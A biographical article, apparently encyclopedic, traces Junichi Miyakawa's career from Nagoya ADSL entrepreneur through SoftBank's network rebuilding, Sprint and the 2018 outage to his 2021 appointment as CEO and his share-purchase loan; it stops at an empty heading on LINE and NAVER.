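# Junichi Miyakawa: From Nagoya Internet Entrepreneur to Chief Executive of SoftBank Corp.

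## Internet companies in Nagoya and the sale to SoftBank, 1991–2003

Junichi Miyakawa (born 1 December 1965) is a Japanese telecoms executive who has been President and CEO of SoftBank Corp. since 1 April 2021. He started as an internet entrepreneur in the Nagoya region, joined the SoftBank group when it bought his broadband company in 2001, and became chief technology officer of its mobile business in 2006.

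Two companies share the SoftBank name. SoftBank Group Corp. is the holding and investment company that Masayoshi Son founded in 1981 and still leads. SoftBank Corp., which Miyakawa runs, is its listed subsidiary and operates telephone and internet networks in Japan. The parent was itself called SoftBank Corp. until 2015, so "SoftBank" in news reports and press releases from 2001 refers to Son's parent company.

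### Momotaro Internet

Miyakawa's official career record begins in December 1991, the month he turned 26, with the post of representative director and president of KK Momotaro Internet. SoftBank's *Biography Junichi Miyakawa* gives the title and date but not what the company sold. Internet access was not yet on sale in Japan that month, although the company's name suggests an internet service provider and SoftBank News, SoftBank's in-house news site, introduces Miyakawa as an internet company founder.

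JPNIC, which administers internet addresses in Japan, dates the country's first commercial service to November 1992, when AT&T Jens launched SPIN. SPIN used UUCP, an older technique that passed mail and files between computers in batches. AT&T Jens began offering direct connections over the Internet Protocol in October 1993, and Internet Initiative Japan (IIJ) followed a month later. IIJ's *Corporate History*, however, lists its own November 1993 service as Japan's first, and Murai, in *The Birth and Evolution of the Internet in Japan*, calls IIJ, which he helped to found in 1992, the country's first commercial provider. Momotaro's date is at least eleven months earlier than any of these services. Companies that wanted to be online in 1991 went through WIDE, an academic network, as partners in joint research.

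Momotaro Internet must therefore have begun as another kind of company, or as one with no internet service to sell yet. It may also have added "Internet" to its name later, but the biography does not make this clear. A regional start-up selling internet access would fit the period from 1994, when new firms, including ventures, began to enter the market, according to JPNIC's chronology.

### Broadband over NTT's copper

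Miyakawa's next company sold ADSL, which sends broadband over existing copper telephone lines. In the late 1990s, the alternative for most households was dial-up, which meant paying for the call. A Doshisha Business School teaching case, *ブロードバンド（ADSL）* (Kita and Nobukuni, 2005), put the cost at about 200 yen an hour, or 6,000 yen a month for someone online an hour a day. NTT, the former state telephone monopoly, offered flat-rate calls at night, but the internet providers' lines jammed at 11 p.m.

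ADSL works because a telephone call uses only a small part of the frequency range a copper wire can carry. Voice uses frequencies below about 4 kilohertz, and ADSL sends data over the same wire at roughly 26 kilohertz to 1.1 megahertz. A small filter in the home, called a splitter, separates the two. Another splitter at the telephone exchange passes the voice signal to NTT's switch and the data to the broadband provider's equipment, which sends it on to the internet. The connection can therefore stay on all day without blocking telephone calls. Engineers designed ADSL for video on demand, so it is fast towards the customer and slow in the other direction (hence "asymmetric"), which also suited web browsing. Typical speeds in 2000 were 1.5 megabits per second down and about 0.5 up, against 0.064 for ISDN, NTT's digital telephone service. The signal drops off steeply beyond about 1.5 to 2 kilometres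 from the exchange.

A provider therefore had to work inside NTT's buildings and on NTT's wires. The teaching case on Tokyo Metallic Communications, which pioneered ADSL over NTT's lines, gives a good idea of how difficult this was, although its names, dates and sums may differ from the real ones. The provider applied to NTT for space in each exchange and waited months. It paid rent for its racks, plus electricity and cooling. Until August 2000, it had to use NTT's approved contractors for installation and pay their prices. For each customer, it faxed NTT to ask whether the line was copper all the way, waited some days for the answer, then faxed again to order the wiring and waited about another week. At first NTT would not disclose which telephone numbers belonged to which exchange.

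NTT had little reason to hurry with ADSL, because it wanted to move its customers straight from ISDN to optical fibre. It also argued that ADSL would interfere with ISDN. This argument had some merit, since Japan's version of ISDN used nearly twice the frequency range of the foreign versions and overlapped with ADSL at the lower end. Cho (2013), in a short history of Japanese broadband, instead blames the slow start on "bureaucracy and sabotage". The business became possible only when the government began, around 2000, to require NTT to rent out its lines and exchange space to competitors.

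The other problem was cash. Tokyo Metallic had budgeted up to 50 million yen to open an exchange with capacity for 5,000 lines, but the actual cost was far higher. Its cheapest service brought in only 5,500 yen per customer per month.

### Nagoya Metallic Communications

Tokyo Metallic took its name from the copper ("metallic") lines and hoped to build a national group of such companies with local investors. Osaka Metallic was its wholly owned subsidiary. Kita and Nobukuni describe Nagoya Metallic as a joint venture with a local internet provider, which they do not name. Momotaro Internet is the most likely candidate because Miyakawa headed both firms, but that is a guess. The Japan Times dates the founding of Nagoya Metallic to May 2000, and SoftBank lists Miyakawa as Nagoya Metallic's president from June. Commercial service was due to start by the end of that year.

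Nagoya Metallic entered a market that barely existed. InternetNews' *Japan's Top 10 Net Stories for 2000* put the number of ADSL subscribers nationwide at 6,000 at the end of 2000, while Cho gives 16,000 for January 2001. By September 2001 Nagoya Metallic alone had 13,000, a strong result for a regional company. Tokyo Metallic, which had a year's head start and served the capital, had 25,000 that June.

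It was also expensive. Miyakawa told SoftBank News in 2021 that he and his colleagues, who were about 35, had to raise 500 million yen every two months to keep the company afloat. He said he got through it by becoming "a money-collecting machine" and ignoring the technology. He was recalling the figure twenty years later, in his employer's own publication, but it looks about right. At Tokyo Metallic's cheapest tariff, 13,000 customers would have paid some 72 million yen a month, far short of the 250 million a month he says he had to find. Under Tokyo Metallic's optimistic budget, 500 million yen would have opened ten exchanges, and in practice it would have opened fewer. Tokyo Metallic raised around 5 billion yen in April 2000 and expected to run out the following February, a rate of roughly 500 million yen a month. The Nagoya company could plausibly have spent half that.

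### Yahoo! BB and the takeover

Tokyo Metallic's cheapest ADSL plan cost 5,500 yen a month, compared with 4,500 yen for NTT's flat-rate ISDN service, but it was ten times as fast according to Kita and Nobukuni's figures. The Japan Times' *NTT announces new ADSL service for Tokyo Osaka* (2000) reported that NTT would begin selling ADSL itself in parts of Tokyo and Osaka on 26 December 2000, for 4,800 yen a month with the modem included. Customers still needed a separate contract with an internet provider.

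SoftBank did far more damage. In June 2001 it announced Yahoo! BB, an ADSL service under the brand of its subsidiary Yahoo Japan, and more than 150,000 people applied on the first day of preliminary orders. The commercial service opened on 1 September at 2,280 yen a month for up to 8 megabits per second. Rivals were charging 5,000 to 6,000 yen, according to SoftBank's *Pioneering “Yahoo! BB ADSL” Broadband Service Brought to a Close*, and Cho likewise describes the price as about half that of other services. SoftBank's *"Yahoo! BB" Broadband Internet Service Progress Report*, from the launch period, shows 1,012,004 reservations but only 40,699 connected lines. It also lists Nagoya among the areas where most of the work in NTT's exchanges was complete, so Miyakawa's home market was one of the first in line. SoftBank could sustain these prices only by losing money, and Cho puts its accumulated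 broadband losses at over 260 billion yen between 2001 and 2005. A company that depended on successive 500-million-yen funding rounds could not absorb losses like that.

SoftBank took over Tokyo Metallic first, disclosing its plan two days after the Yahoo! BB announcement. The Japan Times described the deal as a bailout and reported that Tokyo Metallic owed an estimated 4 billion yen, that its earnings had suffered since NTT entered the market, and that it had lost outside support after the trading house Mitsui withdrew. The buyer was DTH Marketing, a SoftBank subsidiary. It paid 12,500 yen a share in July and ended up with 69.47% of the company, according to SoftBank's *Results of Public Tender Offer for Shares in Tokyo Metallic Communications Corp* (2001). The purchase also brought in Osaka Metallic.

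Nagoya Metallic followed in September, the week after Yahoo! BB's commercial launch. The Japan Times reported that SoftBank acquired 52% of the company and bought 7,000 new shares for 350 million yen, or 50,000 yen a share. If those shares made up the entire 52%, Nagoya Metallic had about 13,460 shares after the deal and was worth about 673 million yen, including SoftBank's investment. That is about 52,000 yen per subscriber, slightly less than a Yahoo! BB customer would pay in two years.

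Nagoya Metallic's value at that share price could have been higher. Tokyo Metallic had helped to set up the company, so SoftBank may have acquired some existing Nagoya Metallic shares when it took over Tokyo Metallic. If so, the 7,000 new shares made up less than 52% of the company, and the total number of shares was larger. The price may also be a poor guide to what anyone thought the business was worth. Fifty thousand yen was the par value of a Tokyo Metallic share, and SoftBank (2001) offered the same amount in a second bid for the remaining Tokyo Metallic shares, open from 6 August to 3 September.

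Because the shares were new, the 350 million yen went to Nagoya Metallic rather than to its existing shareholders. By Miyakawa's figure, it covered about six weeks of the company's funding needs. SoftBank's main contribution was the prospect of more money after that.

Miyakawa describes the sale as the result of an invitation from Son. He told SoftBank News that many people, including Son, felt Japan would be in trouble if his ADSL service disappeared. Son asked him to join SoftBank when the company was about to go public and, as Miyakawa recalls, said, "I'll take care of the other details." According to the newspaper report from the time, however, the number of new subscribers at Nagoya Metallic had "fallen sharply" since SoftBank entered the market. Yahoo! BB had been operating commercially for only a week, so the fall had presumably begun with the June announcement, as customers signed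 up with SoftBank or held off.

The two accounts can both be true. Tokyo Metallic's managers were considering a stock market listing in November 2000, when the company had three months of cash left, as another way to raise money. Nagoya Metallic may well have had similar plans. But by September 2001, a listing would have meant asking investors to back a regional ADSL company whose new orders were drying up and whose competitor charged half as much. Miyakawa leaves out that Son was taking his customers when he invited him in. The contemporary report is the better guide to the company's state in 2001, but Miyakawa is the only source for what Son said to him.

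### From Nagoya to the board of SoftBank BB

Nagoya Metallic officials said the purchase was part of SoftBank's effort to build regional strongholds. Their company was to specialise in services for small and medium-size firms, which in effect left individual customers to Yahoo! BB.

A scheme in Oguchi, a town in Aichi prefecture near Nagoya, is an example of the local company's work under its new owner. In December 2001 SoftBank announced that the town would provide every household, business and public facility with BB Phone, a broadband telephone service. The town would pay 1,080 yen a month for each, 390 for the service and 690 for the modem, so that residents would have it free for about two years. This came to about 7.4 million yen a month for the 6,810 households alone, although SoftBank would waive the first three months. Calls to other BB Phone users would be free, and calls within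 Japan or to the United States would cost 7.5 yen for three minutes. Anyone who also wanted internet access would pay for Yahoo! BB. A trial with about 300 residents was to start in late January 2002, and the full service in May.

Nagoya Metallic's role was to help people install the equipment and give them computer lessons. The announcement names Miyakawa as the company's president, spelled "Miyagawa" in the English text. Three months after the takeover, his company was providing the local staff for someone else's network, but it also had a name and a business in the region, which SoftBank lacked.

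Miyakawa's own position improved faster than his company's. In January 2002 he became president of Osaka Metallic and of Tokyo Metallic, which had helped to found the Nagoya offshoot he headed. In April he also took over DTH Marketing, the subsidiary that had made the bids for Tokyo Metallic. SoftBank's reasons for choosing him can only be inferred, but he had built a customer base more than half the size of Tokyo Metallic's in a smaller market, and he knew how to obtain lines from NTT, which Yahoo! BB needed to do on a much larger scale.

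SoftBank's own accounts date Miyakawa's arrival sometimes to 2001 and sometimes to 2002 because he joined the group in two steps. His company became a SoftBank subsidiary in September 2001, and he stayed on as its president. In January 2002 he took his first post in the group outside that company. SoftBank News and Miyakawa himself use the later year. He remembers facing obstacles that made him wonder whether SoftBank was "on the verge of collapse".

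SoftBank was meanwhile consolidating its broadband operations. Its *Strategic Merger of Four Subsidiaries* (2002) set out a plan to merge three companies into BB Technologies, which operated Yahoo! BB's network, in January 2003. The merged company would have about 2,000 employees and sales of around 300 billion yen, making it the largest operating company in the group. It took the name SoftBank BB, and Miyakawa joined its board in August 2003. According to Cho's figures, Japan had more than 10 million ADSL subscribers by that December, and about a third of them were SoftBank's.

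## Running SoftBank's networks, 2006–2021

SoftBank became a mobile operator by buying Vodafone K.K., the Japanese unit of the British carrier Vodafone. On 17 March 2006 it agreed to pay 1.75 trillion yen for 97.7% of the unit, which had 15 million users and a nationwide network, according to The Japan Times' *Softbank gets Vodafone for ¥1.75 trillion*. The deal closed in April, and Miyakawa became the unit's chief technology officer (CTO) the same month. The unit is now called SoftBank Corp.

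### A weak network and the iPhone

Eurotechnology (2006), a consultancy in Japan, blamed Vodafone's failure in the country partly on infrastructure budgets that were "far too low", which left its coverage and quality well behind those of NTT Docomo and KDDI. Vodafone had also failed three times to introduce 3G, the first generation of mobile networks designed with data in mind. At the end of May 2006, only 3.45 million of its 15.2 million contracts were for 3G, according to Vodafone's *ボーダフォン・ファクトシート* (2006).

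Vodafone also reported coverage of 99.93% of the population, but that figure counts the areas where people live and says little about whether phones work indoors. SoftBank planned to spend more on indoor coverage and on places where phones had trouble connecting, according to Wireless Watch's *Continuation of Customer First Approach*. Fasol's *SoftBank turnaround program for Vodafone-Japan* reports that in April 2006 SoftBank raised its planned investment to 250 billion yen to increase the number of 3G base stations from 20,000 to 30,000.

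SoftBank's spectrum was harder to fix. Its 3G network ran at 2.1 GHz, while Docomo and au, KDDI's mobile brand, also held frequencies around 800 MHz. Radio waves at the lower frequency fade more slowly and pass more easily around obstacles and through walls. *Platinum Band* (Son, 2012) presented tests in which an 800 MHz signal had three times the coverage of one at 2.1 GHz. SoftBank therefore needed more base stations to match its rivals. In fiscal 2010 it invested 14,900 yen per mobile customer, compared with 10,400 at au and 11,700 at Docomo.

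The iPhone, which SoftBank began selling in July 2008, made all this worse. Son (2013) reported in *Towards Network No.1 in Smartphone Era* that SoftBank's mobile data traffic grew sixtyfold between April 2008 and March 2013, more than doubling each year on average. In a SoftBank survey from March 2010, 27% of its customers were satisfied with the network, compared with 51% at each of its two rivals. Son had an interest in making the network look bad, because he used the survey to argue that the government had allocated spectrum unfairly. But outside reports from 2011 also describe frequent complaints about failed connections.

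### Base stations, spectrum and tuning

SoftBank first added base stations. More stations fill gaps in coverage and make each cell (the area that one station serves) smaller, so fewer phones share a station's capacity. The number of stations rose from 65,000 in early 2010 to 180,000 at the end of 2011. A Nomura Securities report that Son cited put the total at 190,000 in March 2012, against about 100,000 for each of the two rivals. By SoftBank's calculation, it had 150 users per station, compared with 350 and 600 for the rivals. SoftBank also moved traffic onto public Wi-Fi, with some 450,000 hotspots by March 2013.

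The extra stations seem to have nearly closed the gap in how reliably phone calls connected. In tests by an outside research company in January 2012, all three carriers connected between 98.2% and 98.9% of calls.

Miyakawa still thought new spectrum was essential to SoftBank. In November 2011 he told the Asahi Shimbun that failing to get it the following year would "topple our company", according to techyes' *Competition grows fierce as Japan’s SoftBank vies for new 900MHz spectrum* (2011). The communications ministry was about to choose who would receive the 900 MHz band, and SoftBank's main competitor for it was eAccess, a smaller carrier. His remark was therefore partly lobbying, but the worry was reasonable because traffic was doubling every year.

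SoftBank won on 1 March 2012, when the ministry approved its plan to build about 16,000 base stations at 900 MHz in the first fiscal year and 41,000 by fiscal 2016, enough to cover 99.9% of the population (SoftBank Mobile, 2012). Service began on 25 July, and by the following March SoftBank had about 20,000 of these stations, more than it had promised.

LTE, the fourth-generation (4G) standard, carries more data over a given amount of spectrum than 3G does. Miyakawa's team bought LTE and 900 MHz equipment from the same supplier, and he said in Nokia Siemens Networks' announcement (2012) that the supplier's familiarity with the existing network would save money and time. LTE service started in September 2012, and the network had 94,000 base stations by March 2014, according to New Breeze's *Toward “No. 1 in the Mobile Internet World”* (2014). A separate network, open since February 2012, was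 compatible with TD-LTE, a variant that sends and receives on the same frequencies in alternating time slots. It ran at 2.5 GHz, which later made SoftBank's experience relevant to Sprint. From March 2013, iPhone users could also connect to the LTE network of eAccess, which had competed with SoftBank for the 900 MHz band. The two networks shared data on congestion so that phones could use the less busy one.

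After the main 3G and 4G construction, SoftBank worked on improving its existing base stations. Miyakawa recalled in Sprint's *A Conversation with Junichi Miyakawa* (2015) that about three years earlier SoftBank had formed a special team of engineers, called "Top-Gun", to improve performance. Such work usually means adjusting antenna angles, transmission power and the point at which a phone switches from one station to the next. SoftBank collected 150 million connection logs a month from apps on the phones of users who had agreed to take part, and used them in designing its base stations.

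Miyakawa also wanted to find faults faster. He said that no network is free of failures, so an operator has to detect them immediately and limit the damage. SoftBank developed tools for this that had automated detection and what he called "self-learning functionality".

By March 2013 Son was claiming that SoftBank's network ranked first. The market research firm Ipsos, which monitored calls to 12,400 smartphone users, gave SoftBank a connection rate of 98.4%, against 98.2% and 98.0% for its rivals. These differences were too small to put any of the three ahead. For data connections SoftBank scored 96.6%, against 96.2% and 95.5%, but those figures came from Agoop, a company in the SoftBank group, and covered only phones that could use the new low-frequency bands. Docomo was still ahead in mountainous areas, and on golf courses it led by 97.2% to 93.7%.

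The best outside evidence is on speed. In tests that users ran with an app from the news site RBB Today, SoftBank averaged 6.8 to 7.8 megabits per second in the Tokyo, Nagoya and Osaka regions, compared with 3.0 to 4.1 for its rivals. Son chose which surveys to present, and none of them separates Miyakawa's contribution from the effect of heavy spending. Still, barely a quarter of customers were satisfied with the network in 2010, and by 2013 it was at least competitive in the cities.

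Son also boasted that SoftBank had gone more than 660 days without an accident serious enough to report to the ministry, meaning one that affected over 30,000 users for more than two hours. Other carriers had reported nine such accidents since June 2011.

### Sprint

SoftBank took control of Sprint, then the third-largest US mobile carrier, in July 2013. RCR Wireless' *Sprint names Softbank exec to newly created technical COO position* reported that Sprint had been replacing nearly all its network hardware, which caused interruptions, and that independent tests found its LTE network smaller and slower than its rivals'. Sprint's great asset was its spectrum in the 2.5 GHz band, which averaged more than 150 MHz. Signals at that frequency do not travel far, so Sprint needed many more sites to use it. Fierce Wireless' *Sprint names SoftBank executive Miyakawa as its new network chief* reported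 that the faster service combining Sprint's three bands was available in only 46 markets.

Sprint created the post of Technical Chief Operating Officer for Miyakawa, effective 1 November 2014 (Sprint, 2014). He reported to the chief executive, Marcelo Claure. The existing CTO, Stephen Bye, and chief network officer, John Saw, reported to Miyakawa. He also kept his board seats at SoftBank's operating companies, according to Converge Digest.

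Miyakawa set out his plan in March 2015. Sprint would first finish building its 800 MHz network wherever the US authorities had completed "rebanding", a reassignment of frequencies to separate commercial signals from emergency services' radios. This would give Sprint the reach and indoor coverage that SoftBank had gained from 900 MHz in Japan. Sprint would meanwhile add LTE sites for capacity and, in the longer term, move network functions into cloud software. Miyakawa brought the Top-Gun engineers from Japan to work with Sprint's regional teams, and introduced SoftBank's fault-detection tools.

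RootMetrics, which tests US networks by driving around with phones, scores each carrier from 0 to 100. Sprint came last in the first half of 2014 with 69.6 and third in the second half with 86.6, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Verizon beats out all other carriers, except in one category*. Miyakawa was at Sprint for only the last two months of 2014. Sprint scored 87.5 in his one full half-year in charge.

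The other carriers' scores also rose. The figures in the table come from eWeek's *Verizon Again Leads Mobile Carrier Rankings, RootMetrics Finds*, TmoNews' *T-Mobile improves in latest RootMetrics US network report* and Fierce Network's *Verizon again takes crown for top U.S. LTE network, RootMetrics says*.

| Period | Verizon | AT&T | Sprint | T-Mobile | Sprint's gap to Verizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
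| First half of 2014 | 81.6 | 79.5 | 69.6 | 71.5 | 12.0 |
| First half of 2015 | 94.5 | 91.8 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 7.0 |
| Second half of 2015 | 94.5 | 91.3 | 86.0 | 80.9 | 8.5 |

Verizon's score fell eight points from 89.7 in the second half of 2013 and then rose thirteen, all within eighteen months. Its network can hardly have changed that much, so some of the movement probably came from the scoring. Sprint's score rose eighteen points in the year to mid-2015, but that was only about five points more than Verizon's gain.

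Sprint did best on calls, taking second place outright in that category in the second half of 2015 (RootMetrics, 2016). It stayed behind T-Mobile on speed and data throughout 2015, although its 2.5 GHz spectrum should have helped most there. RootMetrics' *Verizon Again Takes Overall US Title, AT&T Close Runner-Up* (2015) reported that T-Mobile reached median download speeds of at least 20 megabits per second in 45 of 125 metropolitan areas, well ahead of Sprint.

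Miyakawa was in charge for nine months. In August 2015 Sprint gave responsibility for network planning and deployment to Günther Ottendorfer, from Telekom Austria, and promoted Saw to CTO. *Bye out as Sprint CTO* (Meyer, 2015) reported that Bye was due to leave in July. Miyakawa became a senior technical adviser and the liaison with SoftBank on network strategy. Sprint praised his part in its network plans but credited Saw with improving the network, citing 180 first-place RootMetrics awards in the first half of the year, against 27 a year earlier. It gave no reason for moving Miyakawa. The same week, Fortune (2015) reported that T-Mobile had overtaken Sprint, with 58.9 million connections to 57.7 million.

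SoftBank's *Notice of Change in President & CEO* (2021) credits Miyakawa with contributing greatly to the "dramatic improvement" of Sprint's network and "the reconstruction of its business". The test results partly support the first claim, although most of the improvement came before he could have had much effect. The second is harder to defend, as Sprint was part of T-Mobile by 2021. Son had told investors in November 2017 that Sprint, as the fourth-largest US carrier, was not in a strong position, according to SBI Securities' *【全文】米スプリントとTモバイル“合併交渉停止”の舞台裏* (2017).

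Miyakawa drew a more sober conclusion in *Standing at the Frontier in Implementation of Digital Technologies in Society*. He wrote in 2021 that Sprint had taught him how hard it is to get "the desired return" when both the investment and the assets are large. He had no plans to buy carriers abroad. Instead, SoftBank Corp. would take businesses that already worked in Japan to other countries, with local partners and at lower cost. His account is more convincing because better test scores had not been enough to make the purchase pay.

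### The outage of December 2018

Miyakawa says he returned to Japan in October 2016. His official career record lists him as CTO again from April 2017, and as a representative director, with authority to act for the company, from April 2018.

At 1:39 p.m. on 6 December 2018, thirteen days before SoftBank Corp. was to list on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, its LTE service failed across the country. SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018) attributed the failure to software from Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker. The fault was in the central switches that track phones and control their connections to base stations. SoftBank had about 230,000 base station sites by then, according to its *上場記者会見* (2018).

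In slides for the communications ministry, SoftBank traced the failure to an expired digital certificate, a file that computers use to set up an encrypted connection. Ericsson had embedded the certificate in the switch software, where SoftBank could not see its expiry date. Once it expired, the switches' self-monitoring function stopped working. The software treated this as a system failure and restarted the switches. SoftBank's centres in eastern and western Japan could back each other up, but they ran the same software and failed together. Phones then fell back on the 3G network and overloaded it.

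Engineers needed two hours and fifteen minutes to identify the switches as the likely source. Alarms had come in from all over Japan at once, and they first suspected transmission equipment they had been working on that day. The useful clue came from Ericsson, which reported the same problem at foreign carriers with the same software version, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *情報通信審議会 情報通信技術分科会 ＩＰネットワーク設備委員会（第45回） 議事概要* (2019). SoftBank reinstalled the previous version and restored service nationwide by 6:04 p.m. The outage lasted four hours and 25 minutes and affected about 30.6 million lines.

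SoftBank had taken care in installing the software, introducing the new version over about six weeks that spring while the old one ran alongside it. Such a trial catches faults that appear in ordinary use, but not one that would appear only on a particular date in December.

The next day, Miyakawa was due to join emergency calls with institutional investors about the failure (Hyuga and Kitanaka, 2018, *SoftBank Seeks to Assuage Investors on Mobile Outage Before $23 Billion IPO*). He told reporters that customers had been unable to send texts, make payments or buy plane tickets on their phones, and that the same Ericsson program had failed simultaneously at carriers in ten other countries (AP, *SoftBank mobile subsidiary has bitter debut on Tokyo market*). Ericsson accepted the blame (Sandle, 2018, *Ericsson sorry for software glitch that hits mobile services*). SoftBank Corp.'s shares fell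 15% on their first day of trading, which AP attributed to the outage and to concerns about the company's use of Huawei equipment.

The ministry's concerns went beyond a single certificate. This was the third serious accident of 2018 for SoftBank, which had once advertised 660 days without one. In the formal letter of guidance *電気通信事故に関する適切な対応及び報告について（指導）*, Taniwaki (谷脇) (2019) told SoftBank to make clear who decides what in an emergency, keep in closer contact with its suppliers, give customers better information and share the lessons with other carriers.

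SoftBank checked all its certificates by the end of December and added laboratory tests with the clock set forward. It also planned to install switches from a second manufacturer by June 2019. At a ministry committee meeting in January, one member praised SoftBank for keeping the old software, which he understood some other carriers had not done. Another warned that a second supplier would make the network more complicated to run.

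The committee's chair, Hitoshi Aida, said that engineers still relied on experience to pick the real cause out of a flood of alarms, and suggested that AI might suit the job. Miyakawa had described SoftBank's automated, self-learning fault detection almost four years earlier. Those tools may have worked well on everyday faults, but people had to find the cause of the one on 6 December.

### AI, self-driving and the stratosphere

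Ken Miyauchi, then SoftBank Corp.'s chief executive, had also asked Miyakawa on his return to start work in earnest on AI and the "internet of things" (IoT), which connects sensors and everyday objects to the internet. Miyakawa told SoftBank News that one early result was a system at SoftBank's Takeshiba headquarters in Tokyo that recognises employees' faces at the entrance gate and sets the lift to their floor.

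He also directed an AI partnership with the University of Tokyo. SoftBank described it as a business partnership, so the company presumably wanted products as well as research, but its profile of Miyakawa doesn't mention any. The partnership fit a wider change at SoftBank, which had usually preferred to invest in or buy companies that already had a technology and had paid less attention to its own research. As CTO, Miyakawa set a policy that gave research and development more weight, according to SoftBank's *Interview with Head of the Research Institute of Advanced Technology*.

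Two of the new projects were companies that he ran himself. He became president of HAPSMobile in December 2017. The company is named for the high-altitude platform station, here an unmanned, solar-powered aircraft that would fly in the stratosphere and act as a mobile base station. From that height, one station can serve a far larger area than a mast can, including mountains and sea where masts are impractical. SoftBank unveiled the project in April 2019, according to its *Three Years Ago* (2021). In January 2021, SoftBank still described HAPSMobile as "planning to provide" its network.

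In October 2018, SoftBank and Toyota announced a joint venture, MONET Technologies, to use AI in self-driving transport. Miyakawa became its president in January 2019. He argued that such a service would need a 5G network, strong ties with carmakers and a way to reach passengers, and that SoftBank could reach them through Yahoo! JAPAN and the messaging service LINE. In April 2021 he said that Japan was moving towards "widespread momentum" for self-driving, which suggests that most of MONET's business was still to come.

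He was president of both companies when SoftBank Corp. chose him as its next chief executive. Hideyuki Tsukuda, who had worked on the company's networks from 2G to 5G, took over as CTO in April 2021, according to Tsukuda's profile in *Utilize technology refined through in-house practice to drive digital transformation*.

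## Appointment as chief executive and the business since 2021

SoftBank Corp. took about two years to choose Miyakawa. According to SoftBank, its nominating committee, which advises the board, first defined what the next chief executive would need, then began serious deliberations around the spring of 2020. Miyakawa told SoftBank News that Miyauchi took him aside that October and said he should lead the company "with a technology focus". The board announced its decision on 26 January 2021.

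On 1 April Miyakawa succeeded Miyauchi as chief executive, and Miyauchi replaced Son as chairman. Son stayed on the board with the title "Board Director, Founder". Bloomberg News' *SoftBank's Son to Step Down From Chairman Role at Mobile Unit* (2021) described Miyauchi as one of Son's longest-serving lieutenants, who had joined in 1984, when SoftBank distributed software for personal computers. It put Son's remaining stake in the mobile company at about 40%, still large enough that a successor he opposed would have had little chance of being appointed.

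Atsushi Horiba, an external director who heads the instrument maker HORIBA, chaired the nominating committee. He told SoftBank that there were other candidates "with high managerial skill", but that the committee made technology the deciding factor and then chose Miyakawa unanimously. In his view, Miyauchi had built an enormous customer base, and the task for the next ten years was to use technology to get more value from it. Horiba was also wary of simply picking the winner of a contest between executives, because a contest can miss qualities such as dedication and the ability to win people's cooperation.

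He did not name the other candidates, and no account from outside the company explains why they lost. The committee probably decided the outcome when it made technology the test, since Miyakawa had been chief technology officer for most of the previous 15 years.

Miyakawa took full responsibility for running the business. Miyauchi continued to handle the partnership with Z Holdings, the parent of Yahoo Japan, and dealings with the AI start-ups in which Son's parent company had invested.

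### The 20-billion-yen loan

On his first day, Miyakawa announced that he would buy about 20 billion yen of SoftBank Corp. shares on the market with a loan from the company. He owned 475,600 shares at the time. SoftBank expected the purchase to bring his holding to 14,378,900 shares, or 0.30% of the company, according to its *Notice Concerning President & CEO Junichi Miyakawa's Acquisition of 20 Billion Yen* (2021). This implies a price of about 1,438 yen per share. The new shares would serve as collateral for the loan, according to Arab News' *New CEO Miyakawa to buy 20bn yen of SoftBank shares* (2021).

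Miyakawa said he wanted to show his determination to overcome whatever the company might face. But sources told Jiji Press that the idea came up in talks with Son and others about the responsibilities of company leaders, according to a Jiji report carried by Arab News.

Borrowing the whole sum exposed Miyakawa to far more risk than an executive who receives shares as pay. If the price had fallen by 30%, the new shares would have been worth 14 billion yen against a debt of 20 billion. He might have had to find the other 6 billion himself, depending on the loan's terms. SoftBank's notice does not include those terms or the interest rate.

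The 20 billion yen loan was small for the company, about 2% of a year's operating income. But the collateral, Miyakawa's shares in the company, would lose value when the company did badly, which is also when he would find it hardest to repay. The board would then have to pursue its own chief executive for the money or sell his shares in a falling market.

The loan also gives Miyakawa a personal interest in the dividend. At SoftBank's forecast dividend of 8.80 yen a share for the year to March 2027, the shares he bought would earn about 1.2 billion yen before tax, or 6% of the original loan. In *SoftBank will seek to trigger Japan's digitalization*, he promised to do "whatever it takes" to keep his word to investors on returns. He had good reasons to promise this regardless of the loan, since many people hold the shares for their dividend, but a cut would hurt him more than most because he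 has a loan to service.

Horiba acknowledged that the loan had "prompted a lot of argument". He defended it as a sign of Miyakawa's confidence and his readiness to bear more responsibility than anyone else, and said it raised questions "in a good way". Horiba also chaired the remuneration committee, which had just changed directors' pay so that the performance-related part came entirely in shares and could reach two or three times basic salary. He argued that directors who own shares manage with the same view as long-term investors. This is a reasonable case for directors owning shares, but not a reason for the company to lend the money.

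The purchase has worked out well for Miyakawa so far. SoftBank split each share into ten in October 2024, so the 14.4 million shares expected in 2021 became about 143.8 million. His official biography gave his holding as 165,966,600 shares in 2025, and Zonebourse's *Junichi Miyakawa* lists 175,542,700, or 0.37% of the company, at the end of March 2026. Adjusted for the split, his holding has grown by about 22% since the purchase, and much of the increase probably came from share-based pay. At the price of 214 yen in Japan IR's *Fiscal 2026 Third Quarter Financial Summary [IFRS] (Consolidated)* (2026), the shares he bought with the loan were worth nearly 30 billion yen.

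### Beyond Carrier and "Mother AI"

Miyakawa inherited a strategy called Beyond Carrier, under which SoftBank Corp. had been expanding outside telecoms since the year to March 2018 while keeping them as its core. Miyauchi had carried it out mainly by adding large consumer services: the payment app PayPay, the web portal Yahoo Japan and finally the messaging app LINE. By 2021 the group had 55 million telecoms customers, 80 million Yahoo Japan users, 89 million LINE users and 41 million registered PayPay users. It also had 335 subsidiaries and affiliates, and Miyakawa wrote that each was improving its service separately.

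His "Phase 2" was to connect separate AI systems. He used SoftBank's headquarters as an example. Its lifts use face recognition, but running the whole building well also means taking account of air conditioning, lighting and carbon dioxide levels. A coordinating system, which he called a "Mother AI", uses the separate systems' decisions to recommend the best combination. He expected the same approach to spread to cities, countries and the links between online services, with SoftBank "taking the place of Mother AI".

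This was vague as a plan for a company. A building's single owner can decide how to balance comfort against electricity use, but a messaging app, a shop and a payment service have different customers and aims. Miyakawa did not explain how a coordinating system would choose between them.

The early results were more ordinary. LINEMO, an online-only mobile brand launched in March 2021, did not count LINE use against customers' data allowances. SoftBank's sales staff could offer businesses services that ran on LINE, and some mobile phone shops gained staff who sold digital products to small firms. Miyakawa spent much of his first year on business customers and did some of the selling himself.

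He also wanted investors to stop valuing SoftBank as a telecoms company. The share of revenue from outside telecoms rose from 47% in the first half of the year to March 2021 to 63% five years later, according to SoftBank (2025). The company uses this share to measure its Beyond Carrier strategy, but it somewhat overstates the strategy's success, because part of the rise came from consolidating LINE and PayPay during those five years.

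### LINE, NAVER and A Holdings

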